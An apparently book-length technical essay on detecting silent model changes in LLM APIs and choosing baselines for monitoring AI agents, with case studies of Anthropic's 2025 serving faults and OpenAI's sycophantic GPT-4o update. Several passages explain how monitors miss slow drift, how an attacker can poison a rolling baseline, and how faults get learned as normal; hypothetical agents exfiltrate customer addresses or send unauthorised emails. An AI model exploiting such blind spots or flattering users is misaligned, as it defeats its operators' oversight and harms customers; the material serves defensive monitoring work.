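To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared their method, log-probability tracking, with a 100-question algebra quiz and with the test of Gao and colleagues. Tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the quiz and 0.670 for Gao's test. The uncertainty ranges for tracking and the quiz overlap widely, so tracking may not be more accurate than the quiz. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sampling once an hour for a year costs $0.14 with tracking, $332 with the quiz and $146 with Gao's test. Tracking also reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the quiz did so only when about 6% were deleted and Gao's test only when half were.

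### 37 suspected changes

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one supplier. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With hourly tests, reporting every p-value below 0.01 would have given about 88 false alarms a year per endpoint, or more than 16,000 in all.

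This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Nobody outside the suppliers knows how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

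The rule was far less sensitive than the method was in the laboratory. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the shift of 0.15 in the worked example would not have counted as a change. The suppliers probably made many smaller changes that the trial did not report. The trial found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but this rules out only large changes.

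Most operators can't use the method with every model they rent. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers, returned log-probabilities. A supplier can also block the cheap version of the test by requiring longer outputs, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it set a minimum of 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A change that only shortens answers may leave the first token unchanged.

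### Tests that need only the text

Gao and colleagues compare whole answers, which every supplier returns. Their test sends 25 prompts about ten times each and measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token. The distance between the old and new versions is

similarity among old answers + similarity among new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new

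where each term is an average. If two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones also agree at 12, and an old and a new one agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, before scaling. For an unchanged model it should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers gives a p-value, as in log-probability tracking.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. It did worse in the comparison by Chauvin and colleagues because many of the alterations there were much smaller. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

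If a model's weights are published, an operator can compare a supplier with them on the first day, without any earlier answers. With a local copy of the weights, the operator can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues that *DiFR* (2025) summarises. For each prompt, the test ranks one answer from the supplier among about 100 from the local copy, using the probabilities that the local model assigns. If the two models are the same, the supplier's answer is equally likely to take any rank. Conformal p-values rely on the same reasoning.

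A newer method, B3IT, is nearly as sensitive as tracking log-probabilities, without needing them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero, so that the software should always choose the most probable token, and look for prompts where two tokens tie for most probable. Rounding and noise then determine which one is chosen, so the answer varies between requests, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

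The effect of temperature follows from the formula for choosing between two tokens. If g is one token's lead over the other in the model's raw scores and T is the temperature, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If a change to the model moves g from 0 to 0.01, then at a temperature of 1 the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an operator would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises the probability from 50% to 99.995%.

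To find such prompts, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference and later checks each one with three new requests. If two tokens are still tied, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would cause many false alarms. If the prompts are independent, all five would each give three identical answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

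B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method, a version of Gao's test at temperature zero, had an AUROC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year. About 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one prompt suitable for B3IT.

In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January that sent requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Customers who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

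The oldest approach compares simple properties of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measures features such as word count and emotional tone and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old answers but 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.15.

The word-count test was first run with 11,000 texts in each set. In 97% of trials, it detected a 3% difference in the share of texts written by a second model, but it never detected a 2% difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2% difference in 84% of trials. An operator could run this test on answers already in its log at almost no cost, but a change in what users ask for could then produce the same result as a change in the model.

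| Method | Access needed | Cost at GPT-4.1 prices | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Detects a single step of further training |
| B3IT | Text, at temperature zero | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | Detects a single training step slightly less reliably |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 a year for 25 requests an hour | Detects most quantized or watermarked models but misses many smaller changes |
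| Word counts | Text | About $37 for 11,000 new texts | Detects a 3% share of text from another model |

The costs depend heavily on how many requests each method sends. Log-probability tracking and B3IT cost about the same per request. The last row is an estimate based on the length of the texts in the experiment. If an operator's supplier returns log-probabilities, tracking them is the obvious choice. Otherwise, B3IT is best for frequent checks, and Gao's test is better suited to an occasional audit on the operator's own prompts.

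### A change in the model and a change for the worse

These tests are designed to detect any change, so a positive result is not evidence of harm. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the decoded tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change to how the supplier's software converts tokens into text.

Gao and colleagues tested how well their distance predicts differences in quality on automatically marked programming problems. It explained only about 39% of the variation in the score gap between two endpoints. In some pairs, both endpoints failed nearly every problem, so their scores were almost equal, but their answers were far apart because they failed in different ways. For example, one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

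The direction of a change can also be misleading about its cause. Dima and colleagues generated 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt and 3,000 with an added line that described the model as the darkest and saddest ever, plus an instruction to ignore that line. Individual reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test detected the change easily. A line that described the model as the brightest and happiest also lowered the score, to 0.48.

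An agent's sessions are more useful evidence. A new model may word its answers differently yet call the same tools in the same order, so the old limits on tool calls still work. It may also respond to the letter "x" with nearly the same probabilities but handle refunds differently. When a test is positive, the operator should therefore record a new version from that date, compare the agent's sessions before and after it, run its own quality and safety checks, and decide which baseline to use from then on.

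### Three faults at Anthropic

Damage to a system can be harder to detect than a harmless update. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving software that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this misrouting far more common. In the worst hour on 31 August, 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as before, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

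A configuration error on 25 August occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler fault that could drop the most probable token. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

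Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, rising to 25% when requests are misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 5.16%, and an operator would need about 167,000 requests for that rise to reach three standard deviations. The share of misrouted requests grew twentyfold to 16%, which would raise the overall rate to 8.2% and cut the number of requests needed by a factor of 400, to about 420.

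Testing with fixed prompts would have had the same problem. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, there is about an 82% chance that 24 hourly test requests all reach the right servers. These methods work well when a supplier replaces a model for everyone, but poorly when a fault affects a small share of the traffic.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). A customer who built a baseline from August's sessions would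 have included some of the bad answers without knowing it.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said that it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added tests for unexpected characters, since a simple rule can catch Thai script in an English answer. Detecting the routing fault required comparing the misrouted requests with the rest. Anthropic later counted the misrouted requests, so it must have had some record of which servers handled them. At the rates assumed above, 25% of the misrouted requests would have received bad answers, compared with 5% of the rest, and a few dozen misrouted requests could reveal that difference. Customers could not have made this comparison because they could not tell which servers had answered them.

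## Choosing the baseline: fixed, rolling, per version, side by side or peer group

An operator who knows that an agent has changed must still choose what to compare its next session with. A fixed baseline uses sessions from an approved past period, and a rolling baseline uses sessions from the last few days or weeks. A per-version baseline uses only sessions from the current version. The operator can also run the old and new versions side by side and compare them, or compare the agent with a peer group of similar agents.

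The customer-service agent is a good test case for all five baselines. Before its update, it averages 8 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation of 2. The operator flags sessions that differ from the expected number of calls by more than 6. After the update, the average is 11.

### An approved reference period

A fixed baseline is best for detecting slow change. Suppose the operator's staff reviewed and approved the agent's sessions from January, which averaged 8 calls each. If the average rises gradually to 12 calls over a year, a comparison with January shows the full increase of 4.

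The same rise makes the baseline nearly useless for picking out individual unusual sessions, because about 16% of ordinary ones now exceed the limit of 14 calls. The AWS guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Those alerts are a nuisance if the extra calls come from new products that customers ask about. But if the agent has become worse at finding orders, the alerts are useful, because every day really is worse than January.

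Fixed sets of test prompts also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that recent models were close to perfect on an older test of requests for disallowed content, so the test no longer revealed small changes and OpenAI built a harder one. The old test could still have revealed a large drop, such as a model suddenly failing a fifth of the prompts.

### Recent sessions only

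A rolling baseline adjusts to legitimate change automatically. If customers' questions grow a little longer every month, the expected number of calls rises too, and reviewers see only the sessions that are unusual by current standards. But a rolling baseline can miss slow drift, and we can calculate how much it misses with simple algebra.

Suppose the baseline moves a fraction λ of the way towards each day's average:

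new baseline = old baseline + λ × residual

If the agent's average rises by d calls a day, each day's residual is what remains of the previous one plus the new rise:

new residual = (1 − λ) × old residual + d

The residual stops growing when the baseline also moves by d a day, which happens when λ × residual = d. Starting from zero, the residual therefore climbs towards d/λ and never exceeds it.

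With λ = 0.1 and an alarm set to trigger when the residual reaches 6 calls, a drift of 0.59 calls a day never triggers it, because the residual stays below 5.9. After 30 days, the agent makes about 26 calls per session, up from 8 at the start.

That calculation concerns daily averages, but single sessions vary around the average. Nearly half of them would exceed a limit of 6 once the average residual approached 5.9, and reviewers would notice. A slower drift can go undetected in both daily averages and single sessions. At 0.05 calls a day, the average residual never exceeds 0.5. If the counts follow a bell curve, the share of sessions above the upper limit rises only from about 135 to about 300 per 100,000, even though the average number of calls grows by 18 in a year.

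The fastest drift that can go undetected is λ times the limit, so lowering either lets the detector catch slower drift. A lower limit causes more false alarms. A lower λ gives the baseline a longer memory, but the baseline then takes longer to adjust to legitimate changes. The University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory* describes the same trade-off for forecasts, where a small λ reduces noise but makes the forecast lag behind a trend. Forecasters want little lag, but a detector with a rolling baseline needs it because the lag is its only evidence of drift.

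AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline. After that, it suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or longer for stable ones. During a steady drift, the average of the previous N days lags the current value by (N + 1)/2 days, which is 4 days for a weekly window and 15.5 for a 30-day one. If an alarm fires when a day's count differs from that average by more than 6 calls, it can miss a drift of up to 1.5 calls a day with the weekly window and up to 0.39 with the 30-day one.

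This advice should keep the number of alerts manageable, but it gives the agents that change most the baselines with the least history. AWS gives a slowly rising escalation rate as an example of what anomaly detection should catch, and a weekly window is badly suited to finding one. The long-term charts that AWS also recommends would show the rise, but only to someone who checked them.

A rolling baseline has a different problem just after an update, when it mixes two versions. When half of the window's sessions come from the new version, the customer-service agent's baseline has an average of 9.5 calls per session and a standard deviation of 2.5. Limits set three standard deviations from the average are then 2 and 17 calls. A session with 3 calls is not flagged, although it is four standard deviations below the new version's average. This problem ends once the window contains only sessions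 from the new version, but the baseline then has no earlier data to show what the update changed.

An attacker can exploit a rolling baseline by changing an agent's behaviour in small steps until the harmful behaviour looks normal. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, calls this baseline poisoning. The draft requires operators to keep a 24-hour rolling baseline and a 90-day reference, score events against both, and treat a large gap between the two as a warning. This check works only if the reference stays fixed for long enough. If the 90-day window also rolls forward, its average lags the agent's current behaviour by 45.5 days, so an agent that drifts by 0.05 calls a day is never more than about 2.3 calls above that average.

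A fixed baseline removes the d/λ limit but doesn't guarantee detection. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added a slowly growing error to the velocity readings of simulated robots. Detectors compared a predictive model's errors with those from before the drift. The detection rate rose from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of drift rates, and drifts slower than that went undetected. Each run lasted only 700 steps after the drift began, so the detectors might have caught some of the slower drifts in a longer run. Detection could also come too late. At one drift rate, a one-legged robot fell after an average of 25 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data.

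### A fresh baseline for each version

A per-version baseline starts empty at every update and uses only sessions from the new version. It works best for detecting a single odd session. For the updated customer-service agent, the expected number of calls becomes 11 and the limits become 5 and 17. A session with 4 calls, in which the agent skipped its new checks, is now below the lower limit, but it would have been within the old limits of 2 and 14.

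A new baseline is unreliable while it is small. With 50 sessions, the random error in the upper limit is typically about 0.7 calls, so a limit meant to be 17 could easily be 16.3 or 17.7. About 400 in 100,000 ordinary sessions would exceed the lower of those limits, compared with about 40 for the higher. With 500 sessions, the typical error falls to 0.2 calls.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that financial institutions use a baseline of at least 500 test runs for a high-risk agent, 200 for a medium-risk agent and 50 for a low-risk agent. People must read at least a tenth of the runs and mark the agent's written reasoning as acceptable.

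This baseline stays fixed within a version. Software converts the reasoning in each run into a list of numbers, averages the lists from the latest 100 runs, and measures the angle between that average and the average for the approved runs. To set a limit, it draws two random sets of approved runs, one of 500 and one of 100, measures the angle between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The limit for a high-risk agent is the angle that only 5% of these measurements exceed.

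Splitting the 500 approved runs in half is a common shortcut, but it sets the limit too low because two sets of 250 differ less by chance than a set of 500 and a set of 100. In a simulation, the shortcut flagged unchanged high-risk agents about 90% of the time instead of 5%. With the right set sizes, the method separated all ten unchanged agents from all seven altered ones. The data were artificial and the alterations large, so real agents would be harder to separate.

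When the underlying model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard its baseline and reinstate it only after it passes tests and has a new baseline. This avoids accidentally comparing one version with another, but it assumes that the operator learns of the change in time and can do without the agent for a while.

Discarding the old baseline also removes the evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed. If the updated agent's three extra calls copied each customer's address to an outside server, every session would contain them, so none would be an outlier. Similarly, no email stood out when an agent had sent them all without permission. People who read the test runs might catch the fault because they would compare the runs with the agent's task as well as with one another.

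### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update with this kind of fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that was much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

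A per-version baseline built from the first weekend's conversations would have included the flattery as normal behaviour. The operator would also have needed new baselines quickly, because the release, the system prompt change and the rollback all happened in less than a week.

OpenAI compared the new version with the old one before the release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

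A comparison with the old version can fail if it measures the wrong quantity. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. People often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score better on user ratings. OpenAI had also begun using those ratings as a reward in training, which probably made the model more sycophantic. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

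The expert testers could judge the new version against a different baseline, the behaviour OpenAI had approved. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know its behaviour rules well. Their impressions were vague, and a company that blocked every release because a few people felt uneasy would release very little. But in this case those impressions were the best available evidence that the version had changed for the worse.

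OpenAI has since measured sycophancy directly. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes scores from the GPT-5 system card for a fixed set of prompts. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The difference between versions is easy to see once someone has defined what to measure. These figures don't include the withdrawn update, so we don't know how it would have scored.

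### Old and new versions side by side

When an operator compares Monday's sessions with those from before a weekend update, anything else that changed over the weekend can look like an effect of the update. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent averages 8 calls per session one week. The shop then introduces a delivery charge on the day it updates the agent, and customers start asking longer questions. The operator sends some customers at random to each version that day, and the old one averages 9 calls while the new one averages 11. The delivery charge accounts for 1 extra call and the update for 2, but an operator who compared the new version only with the previous week would attribute all 3 to the update.

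Software companies call the small trial group a canary. In 2018, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source tool that automates the comparison. As Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta*, an operator might send 1% of traffic to a few servers running the new version and compare them with newly started servers running the old one. Kayenta tests each chosen measurement and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the release continues, waits for a person's approval or is rolled back.

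The baseline copy should be newly started because how long a system has been running can affect its behaviour. For example, an agent that has been running for months may have notes on returning customers, while a new copy has to look everything up. If the new version were compared with the long-running agent, those extra calls would be wrongly attributed to the version change. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends starting both groups at the same time, with the same size and kind of traffic. It also recommends at least 50 data points per measurement and suggests three hours as an initial run length.

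Netflix slides from QCon New York (2015) show 88 servers running the old version normally, 6 running the new one and 6 running the old one for comparison. If the customer-service agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and the operator divides them in the same proportions, each small group gets about 600. The two groups' average calls per session would usually differ by about 0.12 by chance, so an increase of 2 under the new version would be obvious within a day. The log must record which version handled each session, because otherwise the operator would see only a rise of 0.12 in the overall average.

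A canary is much worse at finding rare harm. If the new version leaks a customer's data in one session out of 10,000, there is only about a 6% chance that 600 sessions include a leak. A longer trial would help, but it would delay the update and keep two versions in service for longer.

The two groups also have to stay separate. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that a reply from the new version may change what a user asks next, and that the old version may then receive that next request. An operator can avoid this by assigning each customer to one version for the whole trial.

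A side-by-side comparison can also miss a fault that affects both groups. If a supplier replaces the model behind both versions of the agent, or a shared database starts returning the wrong prices, the difference between the groups may stay at zero. Google recommends checking absolute measures of health as well. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) acknowledges a related weakness in the system that Google used for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system looked for relative differences, which work very badly for a quantity that is usually zero. The number of emails an agent sends without permission should usually be zero, so a rule on the absolute number is safer.

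### Similar agents

A peer group is most useful for a new agent, which has no history. Suppose the shop runs 20 customer-service agents, one per country, that average about 8 calls. A new agent for Norway starts on Monday and averages 16. With only a per-version baseline, the operator would have to collect sessions before judging any of them, and would then treat 16 as normal. By comparing the new agent with the other 20, the operator can see on the first day that the difference needs explaining, though the reason may just be that Norwegian orders are in two databases.

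Comparing an agent with its peers can also avoid false alarms when a change in users' behaviour affects the whole group. If the delivery charge adds one call to every agent's sessions, only an agent with a larger increase, such as 8 calls, stands out. Sharif requires a recognised authority to certify each group's members, so that an agent cannot avoid detection by joining a group with looser standards.

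The comparison fails when all the agents share the updated model. If all 20 rise from 8 to 11 calls, each has a residual of zero. Agents that run on the same model aren't independent of an update to it, although Sharif describes the peer group as an independent reference that is hard to poison. A comparison with agents on another supplier's model would still reveal the change, but those agents are likely to differ in other ways too.

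An operator that controls the update can avoid this by giving it to half of the agents first. The two groups can start with different averages, because the operator compares how much each group changed. Suppose the updated group rises from 7 calls to 10 while the other group rises from 9 to 10. Comparing only the new averages would show no difference, but the updated group rose by 3 and the other by 1, so the update accounts for 2 of the 3 extra calls. Economists call this difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which might not be true if the delivery charge applied in only some countries.

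### Two questions and two baselines

The table shows what each baseline can reveal about the updated agent in the delivery-charge example. It assumes that the charge stays in place, so the new version keeps averaging 11 calls, and that the rolling baseline has λ = 0.1.

| Baseline | Expected calls | Residual of a typical session (11 calls) | Residual of a session that skips its checks (4 calls) |
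|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | +3 | −4 |
| Rolling, on the day of the update | 8 | +3 | −4 |
| Rolling, two months later | 11 | 0 | −7 |
| Per version | 11 | 0 | −7 |
| Side by side | 9 | +2 | −5 |
| Peer group, all updated | 11 | 0 | −7 |

With a limit of 6, only a baseline with an expected value of 11 flags the session that skips its checks. But those baselines give a typical session a residual of zero, which hides the shift. The session's distance from the fixed baseline is the sum of two parts:

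4 − 8 = (4 − 11) + (11 − 8) = −7 + 3 = −4

The −7 measures how unusual the session is for its version, and the +3 measures how far the version's normal behaviour has shifted. They partly cancel, so an operator who looks only at the total of −4 can miss both. A baseline that follows the new version can't show that shift, whatever limit the operator sets.

An operator therefore needs a per-version baseline to decide whether a session is odd for its version, and an approved reference to decide whether the version has moved away from approved behaviour. A side-by-side trial can then split the shift of 3 calls into 2 from the update and 1 from the delivery charge. The trial doesn't replace the approved reference, because operators usually compare a new version only with the one before it. If ten updates each add half a call, and the operator accepts any difference below one call, every update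 passes and the agent makes 5 more calls than it did at the start. A rolling baseline misses gradual change over days for the same reason.

The approved reference also needs a different kind of limit, based on how much change matters. With thousands of sessions, even a shift of 0.1 calls is too large to be chance, but few people would care about it. The operator should decide in advance how much change it will accept without a review. For a serious fault, such as sending customer data to an outside server, that amount may be zero.

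Averages can hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026) proposes giving both versions the same requests and measuring how often they choose a different type of outcome:

D = number of requests with a different outcome / number of requests

Suppose the customer-service agent handles 1,000 saved refund requests. The old version approves 300. The new one refuses 20 of those but approves 20 others, so the total is still 300. D is 40/1,000, or 4%, and the operator has 40 cases to read, some of which may be corrections. Because an agent can give different answers to the same request, the operator should first run the old version twice and measure how often its decisions differ.

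*RADE* warns that D misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. A sycophantic answer counts as the same type of outcome as any other answer, so D could have been zero for the GPT-4o update. The paper therefore recommends also scoring whether answers are correct, and testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as a permanent one. The permanent set makes versions comparable over years, and the fresh set includes requests that customers have only recently begun to make.

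*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that operators should group test cases by risk, run each case several times, and store the results with the prompt and model versions. Grouping matters because better answers about opening hours could offset worse decisions about refunds in a single average.

The scoring method can change too. If a language model judges how sycophantic an agent's answers are, an update to the judge can look like an update to the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. Because these items never change, a shift in the judge's scores for them indicates a change in the judge, not the agent.

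This can happen even when the judge's name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used one dated version of GPT-4o as the judge. An effect that averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper is too confident in calling a silent update the only plausible explanation, since a fault in the software that reads the judge's answers could also produce a zero in every run. Human-scored anchor items would have helped show whether the scores themselves had changed.

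### Cost, old data and withdrawn versions

The most common objection to keeping two baselines is the cost. Help Net Security's *Scanner flags odd logins and API spikes without rescanning weeks of logs*, a report on a product launch, describes security tools that search weeks of stored data for every check, so teams can afford to run them on only a few sources. Scanner's product avoids this expense by computing baselines as the logs arrive.

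An approved reference can take even less storage, because it doesn't change from day to day. To compare averages and spreads, the operator needs only the number of sessions, the average and the standard deviation for each quantity. For 20 quantities and 10 types of request, that is at most 600 numbers. Sharif's draft uses similar summaries, with percentiles and the mix of event types. But the operator can't use a summary to investigate questions that nobody thought of when making it. A company that had kept only word counts and user ratings from early 2025 could not later have measured how sycophantic its old model was, so it makes sense to keep a sample of complete sessions too.

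Running two versions side by side takes more computing than storing numbers, and a trial also delays improvements. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrained conventional prediction models when the data changed and put each new model through a canary trial before full use. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the trial gave better results on 11 of the 13 data streams tested, after all penalties were counted. One likely reason is that the trial kept outdated models in use for longer. The data can also change during a trial, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

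This is good evidence against putting every update through a long trial when updates are frequent and easy to make. It applies less to agents that can do serious damage, because the experiment counted every wrong prediction equally. Sending one customer's medical file to another customer is a much worse mistake than recommending the wrong shoe size. An operator could reserve side-by-side trials for updates to agents that can spend money, delete data or send messages, and use saved test cases for the rest.

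Storing old sessions creates privacy problems, since they may contain names, payments and documents. In the draft, Sharif tells operators to minimise personal data, encrypt what they store and delete it when the law requires. Sharif also recommends treating the baselines as confidential, because they can reveal how groups of users behave. Invented or carefully anonymised test cases reduce the problem but may omit the strange requests that real customers make. An operator could write new test cases modelled on those requests before deleting the originals.

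The hardest objection to side-by-side comparison is that the old version may no longer be available. Suppliers withdraw models, and an operator that rents one can't keep a copy. The operator can still save the old version's answers to a fixed set of requests before the withdrawal date and send the same requests to every later version. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the saved answers may be the only direct evidence of how the old one behaved.

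Agents are harder to test this way because their tools give different results over time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that replays recorded tasks with the stored results of each tool call. The new model receives the same information as the old one, and the software compares their observations, inferences and final conclusions. No live tools run, so replaying a refund doesn't issue it again. The paper suggests a set of 50 saved investigations. This would reveal a broad change, but behaviour that occurs in 2% of tasks has about a 36% chance of being absent from all 50.

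Replay becomes less exact when the new model takes different steps from the old one. If the new agent checks the customer's address and the old one never did, the record contains no result for that call. The operator then has to simulate an answer, use a test copy of the database or end the replay there. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also treats agents that use many tools as a special challenge, though it reports promising results.

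For ordinary conversations, replay is simpler. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI then searches the new replies for bad behaviour and estimates how often it would occur after release. If OpenAI keeps the old replies, they can serve as a reference even after the old model stops running. But each test replaces only one reply in a conversation the user had with the old model, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model over many turns.

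## Updating the baseline without learning faults as normal

If an update introduces a fault, the new per-version baseline will contain it, and the detector may learn it as normal behaviour. Waiting for more sessions makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove the fault.

### Too few sessions

Suppose an agent handles 500 sessions a day and the operator wants to flag only 1 harmless session in 10,000. With n baseline sessions, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs 9,999 clean sessions, which take 20 days to collect. If updates arrive every two weeks, each version is replaced before it has produced enough sessions.

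Even after 20 days, the limit is imprecise because it equals the single highest score in the baseline. In about one baseline in twenty, that score is so low that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 3 in 10,000.

A small service may not need such a strict limit. After one day, the operator can already limit false alarms to 1 in 501 harmless sessions, or about one a day. The shortage matters more for a service that divides its sessions into many types, each with its own baseline.

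The operator can also borrow information from the old version. For an average, the usual method is to weight both versions:

expected value = (n × new average + m × old average) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of new sessions, and m is the number of new sessions that the old average counts as. If single sessions have standard deviation σ and updates typically move the average by about τ, the best choice is m = σ²/τ². The customer-service agent's sessions have a standard deviation of 2 calls. If its past updates typically moved the average by half a call, m is 4/0.25, or 16. This update moved the average unusually far, from 8 calls to 11, so the formula's result is still too low after 16 new sessions, at 9.5 calls, but it reaches 10.7 after 144. The old average stops mattering within a day for common requests, but it matters for months for a type of refund that customers request twice a week.

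Extreme scores need more data than averages do. One solution is to subtract each version's own average from its sessions and combine the residuals, giving each old one a weight w below 1:

p = (1 + new scores at least as large + w × old scores at least as large) / (1 + n + w × N)

With n = 500 new sessions, N = 50,000 old ones and w = 0.2, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,501. The operator can therefore use the 1-in-10,000 limit after one day, but this assumes that the update changed the average and not the spread. If the spread doubled, the highest new scores would determine the limit, and the real false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 500. If the spread halved to 1 call, the detector would miss a session six calls, or six standard deviations, above the average. The session's p-value would still be about 0.0014, because many old sessions were that many calls above their own average.

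Another way to borrow from the old detector is to keep the parts that the update does not affect. *Dividing Deep Learning Model for Continuous Anomaly Detection of Inconsistent ICT Systems* (Tajiri, Ikeda and colleagues, 2020) is about detectors that read all of a network's measurements at once. Replacing one piece of equipment can change the list of measurements and make the whole detector unusable while engineers collect new data. Tajiri and colleagues split the detector into smaller ones, each covering measurements that vary together. On a benchmark of network attacks, one large detector had an AUROC of 0.934 and eight small ones had 0.937. Eight groups chosen at random still scored 0.924, so the choice of groups had only a small effect on this benchmark. They did not test the accuracy of the small detectors after a real equipment change.

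For an agent, this would mean that checks on how much data it reads can continue when an email tool is added. But replacing the model probably changes every measurement, so no part of the old detector would be safe to keep.

### A fault in the new baseline

Suppose the new version has run 10,000 sessions, and in 200 of them (2%) it copied a customer's address to an outside server. These 200 have the highest anomaly scores. If the operator sets the limit at the top 0.1% of all scores, the detector flags ten of the faulty sessions and misses the other 190. If the operator instead set the limit at the top 0.1% of scores from the 9,800 clean sessions, the detector would catch all 200 and raise about ten false alarms.

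Reviewers could easily miss this problem because every alert they read is correct. But ten alerts with the same fault are a strong clue, and a reviewer who notices the outside server can search the log for the remaining cases.

Contamination does more damage when it also lowers the scores. A sequence model trained on clean sessions might give the copying step a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits of surprise. If it learns from the contaminated sessions, the probability rises to about 2% and the surprise falls to 5.6 bits, which many harmless steps exceed. The faulty sessions no longer have the highest scores, so reviewers may see none of them.

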